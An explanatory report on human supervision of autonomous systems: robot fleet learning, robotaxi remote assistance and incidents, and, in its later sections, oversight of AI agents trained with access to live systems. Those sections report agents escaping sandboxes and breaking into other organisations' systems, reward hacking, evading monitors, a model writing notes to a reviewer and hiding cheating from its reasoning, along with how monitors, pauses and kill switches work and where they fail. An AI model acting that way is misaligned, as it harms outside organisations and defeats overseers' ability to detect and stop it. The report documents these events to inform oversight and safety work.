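All of this assumes that the robots need help at unrelated times. If a power cut stops 24 robots at once and each needs two minutes of help from the same supervisor, the last one waits 46 minutes, even if few robots needed help earlier that week.

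A machine waiting for a human's answer needs a safe state, in which nothing gets worse if no answer comes. For a driverless car this is a *minimal risk condition*, typically a stop at the side of the road, which the car has to reach without help. But a stop that is safe for the passengers may block an ambulance.

### Choosing which robot to help first

Answering requests in order of arrival is a poor rule if one robot is about to damage something and another has merely paused. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, give each robot a priority score instead. The score depends on the robot's situation and on the current policy, which all the robots share. At every time step, the system assigns supervisors as follows:

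1. A supervisor who is resetting a stuck robot finishes the reset. One who is steering a robot continues for at least a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.
2. After that, the supervisor stays if the robot still has high priority.
3. Any free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

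The researchers' own version of the score, called C.U.R., puts robots that can't continue first, then those whose networks are uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. But at the start of a run, it leaves stuck robots idle while the supervisors steer a few working ones, because steering produces training examples for the policy and a reset doesn't. That makes sense in a laboratory, but a company couldn't leave stuck cars on the road to collect better data.

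Hoque and colleagues measure success by the *return on human effort*:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. Each completed task earns a reward of 1, and the researchers measure human time in units of 100 time steps. If 10 supervisors spend 500 units helping 100 robots complete 3,000 tasks, the return is about 0.6. If they spend only 250 units on the same number of tasks, the return is about 1.2.

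In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other scoring methods in all three environments, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. But return on human effort has no separate term for accidents. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, C.U.R. had a higher return than the other methods even though its robots needed more resets for dropped cubes. For machines that can injure people, a company would also need a limit on accidents, regardless of the return.

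The supervisors in those simulations were programs. When two people helped four real robot arms push blocks, C.U.R. was only slightly ahead. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the robot uncertain in situations where it doesn't need help. The model assumes that supervisors understand each new situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay, so a fleet sized by this model would have too few supervisors.

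The fleet learns by copying its supervisors rather than by reinforcement learning, which has a smaller part in the study. The researchers used it in training the programs that stood in for people and in the critic that estimates each robot's risk of getting stuck.

### Learning from help after deployment

A company that records its supervisors' corrections can use them to reduce later requests for help. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, which reweights its experience after a person takes over. It learns from the weighted steps by behavioural cloning and keeps training new policies while the robot works. Because a working robot keeps producing data, Sirius also has to train within a memory limit.

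Sirius still needs a person to watch the robot, and its developers named automatic error detection as a promising next step. *ARMADA* (2025) adds this, so one person can supervise several robots. After two rounds of further training, ARMADA's intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Some of that difference arose because ARMADA had more room to improve. It needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round because it rewinds the robot after a failure.

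The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses reinforcement learning. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model of the same name and the method behind it, RECAP, which learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's corrections. RECAP uses a value function to calculate each action's advantage, labels the action "yes" or "no" accordingly, and trains the model to produce actions that match a given label. Once deployed, the robot can then run the model with the label set to "yes".

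For example, if a robot folding a shirt drops a sleeve, the value falls and the action gets a "no". If picking the sleeve up again raises the value by more than expected, that action gets a "yes". Plain imitation would have to discard the first action or risk copying it, whereas RECAP can keep both in the training data. But the labels depend on the value function, so if it overrates a clumsy movement, the robot will learn to repeat it.

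The label could also affect the robot's behaviour too strongly. Some earlier methods amplify the difference between labelled and unlabelled behaviour while the robot is running, and *π\*0.6* warns that strong amplification can make movements aggressive.

UniIntervene++, from October 2026, needed very little human control while training on test tasks, but its results don't show that a working fleet would need as little.

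### What robotaxi assistants may do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other six companies sent similar letters. Markey's office then compared the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* and added figures from follow-up questions.

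| Company | What assistants may do | One-way delay of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, move the car a short distance, or drive it slowly | Not disclosed |
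| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |

At six of the companies, the car's software keeps control and decides whether to follow the advice. But Tesla's assistants, according to its letter, can take over directly as a last resort once the car is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles (16 km) an hour. This lets Tesla move a stranded car without sending someone to it. Waymo's letter describes a narrower tool that would let a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo had never used it outside training.

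Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. If the connection takes 0.3 seconds and the person takes one second to react, a car moving at 16 km/h travels almost six metres in that time. At 50 km/h it would travel 18 metres, so Tesla's speed limit is an important protection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for advice.

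The office also criticises Waymo for its slower connection to assistants abroad. The extra tenth of a second is small compared with the time an assistant needs to look and answer, which Waymo says brings the total to "a matter of seconds". A car that needed an answer within a fraction of a second would be unsafe with assistants in either country. All seven companies say their vehicles don't depend on fast answers, and Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

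None of the seven letters mentions reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about remote supervision but not about how well it works for reinforcement learning systems. Motional comes closest to describing a learning loop. It says that paths its assistants review can become training data for the whole fleet, but not what kind of training it uses. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' requests for help in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These are shares of all requests, so they show that the cars got better at passing obstacles relative to other problems, but not how much less help they needed overall.

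### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 cars. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. They work as a pool rather than watching particular cars, much like the shared queue in the warehouse. Each request goes to an available assistant with the right training, who answers it and returns to the pool.

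The ratio doesn't show how much help the cars need. Measuring that would require knowing how often they request it, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Waymo called its figures a trade secret and said the raw number of requests reveals little, partly because its software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers.

Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the help its cars receive. Seventy assistants can work at most 4,200 minutes in an hour, and the fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. The assistants therefore spent no more than about 11 seconds per mile, or under two minutes per trip. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could give at most one every three miles or so. The true rate must be lower, since assistants with no idle time would soon have a long queue of requests, but it could be one answer every ten miles or one every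 thousand.

Waymo is right that a single total would mix serious requests with trivial ones, such as checking whether the car is clean or a passenger has left. It could solve this by publishing separate figures for each kind of request. Outsiders would also need to know how long cars wait for a response at the busiest times.

Without such figures, crash statistics can't show how safe the software is alone. Waymo says its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas, but those cars had help from remote human assistants.

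### When the whole fleet asks for help

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets.

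Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car was doing what its designers intended. Stopping to request help was cautious for a single car, but it lengthened the queue for the others and blocked the road.

The cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, assistants may have to free particular cars first so the rest can move. Fleet-DAgger's rule can't account for this because it scores each robot separately, on the assumption that robots don't affect each other. A better score would include how many other vehicles a stopped car is blocking.

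According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then announced a software update to make them cross dark intersections more decisively. If the cars ask for help less often, the queue of requests is shorter, but people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them, move requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. This keeps demand within what the assistants can handle, provided the company acts before the cars are stranded.

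### When the assistant is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car's software sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

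All seven companies say their software would reject unsafe advice. The car can do this when its own sensors contradict the assistant, for example when they detect a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the software requested help because it couldn't confidently identify what its sensors had detected, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Advice is hardest to check in the situations where the car needs it. When the car detects a possible school bus, a safer design would ask a second person to confirm a "No" or wait until the bus moves. More cars would wait longer, but a wrong answer could kill a child.

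Markey's office cites the incident in asking whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow. But the NTSB says the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against using assistants abroad. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

Waymo grades its assistants on how correctly and quickly they respond, and takes them off live work after a mistake until they have retrained. An auditor found in 2025 that Waymo's programme followed the industry's guidelines. Grading speed keeps the queue short, but it could also encourage assistants to answer before looking carefully.

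If a company trains its cars on remote assistants' answers, one mistake, such as labeling this bus harmless, could spread to the whole fleet. Nothing indicates that Waymo trained its cars on this answer, but a company that trains on such answers needs to check them first, especially the rare ones about serious dangers.

Assistants also help after a crash, when the car can't handle the situation alone. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

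### What the rules require

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls a comprehensive update. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains the rules on remote work. Remote drivers, who drive the vehicle themselves, need a special permit, while remote assistants, who help in other ways, need only a valid driving licence. The rules also set training standards for both groups.

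Tesla's assistants would probably count as remote drivers whenever they take direct control, but its letter describes a service in Texas. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the company told regulators its California service used both drivers in the cars and remote operators.

Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies will need a licence and an emergency plan. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has asked safety officials to investigate, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

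A driving licence shows that a remote assistant knows the rules of the road, but the power cut and the school bus incident exposed other weaknesses. A rule to address these weaknesses would require companies to show that they can handle a sudden rush of requests and to report how often their assistants give wrong answers.

Regulators can also restrict vehicles because of how they drive. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) adds that Waymo had already paused freeway service in May over similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles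 in June, and resumed the service in July.

Neither article mentions whether the cars requested help. If they didn't, more assistants would have made no difference, because Waymo's assistants respond to requests and don't watch for trouble. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. In the meantime, the company has stopped freeway rides in all its markets and is testing there with a person behind the wheel.

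## Training software agents that can reach live systems

A software agent is a language model that can use tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text, which it uses to choose the next command. In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or finding a security flaw, and a grader's scores serve as the reward.

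A simulated robot can't break anything outside its simulator, but a software agent's commands run on real computers. The agent works in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that engineers isolate from other systems. If the engineers misconfigure it, or the sandbox software has a flaw, the agent's trial and error can continue on other people's machines. On several occasions in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

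The reward can encourage this. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the test that checks the answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 real training environments open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tried to get around monitoring. The version from before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated the result of every command, so the experiment put no real system at risk. Anthropic's own incidents happened during evaluations, but the company suspects that flawed training environments contributed to them.

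### Too many steps to watch

If 1,000 agents train at once and each issues a command every ten seconds, together they issue 360,000 commands an hour. If a person could judge each command in 0.8 seconds, as when watching Pong, checking them all would take 80 people working without a break. But a person needs longer to understand a command and its output than to see where a paddle is. At 15 seconds each, the work would take 1,500 people, more than one per agent.

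People therefore approve the environment and the agent's permissions before the run, review some of the records, and stop the run if something goes wrong.

### Approving the environment

When outside organisations test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to check the sandbox before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet connection. They should confirm that the task is solvable too, because an agent that can't complete its task often looks for workarounds, which may take it outside the permitted systems.

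The wording of the task matters too. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, testers told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have it. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that the systems they found were real. It now recommends telling models "You should not access the internet" instead of making a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false.

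Approval becomes less reliable when there are too many environments to check. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

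In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one could veto the run. Their performance reviews would also take safety into account.

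These managers have time to think, unlike someone monitoring commands in real time. But they can assess only the risks the document covers, and a configuration error that nobody has noticed won't be in it. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in older industries.

### Samples and flags

Reviewing a random sample of transcripts usually uncovers common problems but often misses rare ones. If a certain kind of cheating occurs in 100 transcripts and reviewers read a random 5% of the full set, the chance of finding at least one example is over 99%. If a serious breach occurs in only three transcripts, the chance is about 14%.

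Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of US Rep. Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident.

Alternatively, software can read everything and pass suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that does this in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model generates. If they detect a possible problem, larger automated investigators, which use more computing power, examine the agent's reasoning and actions and alert people to serious cases. The monitoring uses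 about 20% as much computing power as generating the output it checks.

A company might want more than one stage to reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. Suppose agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, of which ten are harmful. The first stage flags nine of the ten, plus 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. At ten minutes each, people would need about 168 hours to read one day's flagged transcripts. If a second stage removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine harmful transcripts, the reading takes less than ten hours, but two of the original ten harmful transcripts never reach a person.

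OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the records of its July incident, in which agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, and agents in a recording can't adapt to a new monitor.

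Reviewers also need records that the agents can't alter. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects suspicious activity. For the most urgent alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Under the September guidelines, the run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

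OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name, introduced in November, that stops research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or an automated system orders a stop, the job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. This default works because pausing a training run usually harms nobody.

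Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done. The surrounding program may also keep running after the model stops, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on false alarms.

The 35 seconds are also a small part of the total delay. If the alert and the human decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every ten seconds issues about 360 commands before the stop. The sandbox has to contain the agent for that hour. Anthropic has therefore added a classifier that works more like the blocker in the Atari experiments. If the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the command before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

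### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also stopped whole categories of work after incidents:

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What the company required before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident; early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, also evidence from smaller ones |
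| Anthropic, described 31 August | Unauthorised actions by its models during outside tests | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks; some cyber evaluations | A classifier that monitors the environments; manual review of some of them |
| OpenAI, September | A research model in training gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | No internet access; repairs after its own agents had attacked the sandboxes |

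OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that guardrails it already used in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Its monitoring had not covered all training and test runs with tools. The August pause gave the company time to extend that coverage, though many jobs stayed on hold until they met the new security requirements.

Just over a month after OpenAI announced its stronger safeguards, another model breached its isolation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to 20 September. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

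OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, during the September pause, the company moved frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. According to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

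Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

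OpenAI has since made some of the emergency measures permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that frontier training should have no live internet access and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. The company also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or an improved classifier. It later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

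In each case, the company that wanted to continue training also decided when it was safe to continue. OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage because it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its leaders have proposed shared standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set capability level, but left open who would enforce them.

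A company can also undo training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training of its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company restarted training from a copy saved before the habit appeared. Restarting removes what the model learned after that copy was saved, but it does not undo the effects of anything the model did on somebody else's system.

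### When the user is the supervisor

Once a coding agent is in use, the person who gave it the task often has to approve its commands. Suppose an agent asks for permission 40 times an hour and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user will see about one harmful request in 50 hours of approving harmless ones. People become less watchful under these conditions.

Neither Anthropic's August post nor OpenAI's gives figures on how often users approve harmful requests, interrupt an agent or stop reading what it does. A user who rarely sees a harmful command and has other work to do may well catch a smaller share of them than the doctors in the sepsis experiment did. Anthropic's experience with its environment reviewers also shows that people can dismiss a correct warning even when judging warnings is part of their job.

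People who approve commands one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence, because each command can look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that OpenAI had to withdraw from internal use after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. One cause of the failures was that models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that follows the whole session. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit set by the user, the monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

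If a monitor asks the user to approve only the actions it flags, the user has fewer requests to judge and more reason to take each one seriously, but depends on the monitor to notice trouble. Restricting the agent's permissions from the start reduces that dependence. An agent that can change only a copy of a database doesn't need approval for every change, and a mistake leaves the original intact.

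### What automated reviewers can take over

Automated reviewers can read every transcript, sort the suspicious ones and block clear violations faster than a person could. Agents can also test a sandbox far more persistently than a human security team. People still have to decide what an agent may access and whether a task is worth the risk. They also have to judge unclear cases, though people make mistakes there too, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

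Reviewers can also catch a model more easily when it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. If training penalises the model for revealing cheating in its reasoning, it may learn to stop writing about it and go on cheating. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning. Anthropic discovered that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the reasoning, and it changed its rewards and environments to make this less likely. It also modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Penalising an agent for being overridden creates the same problem.

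OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Tests before release can also miss serious problems. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted limits.
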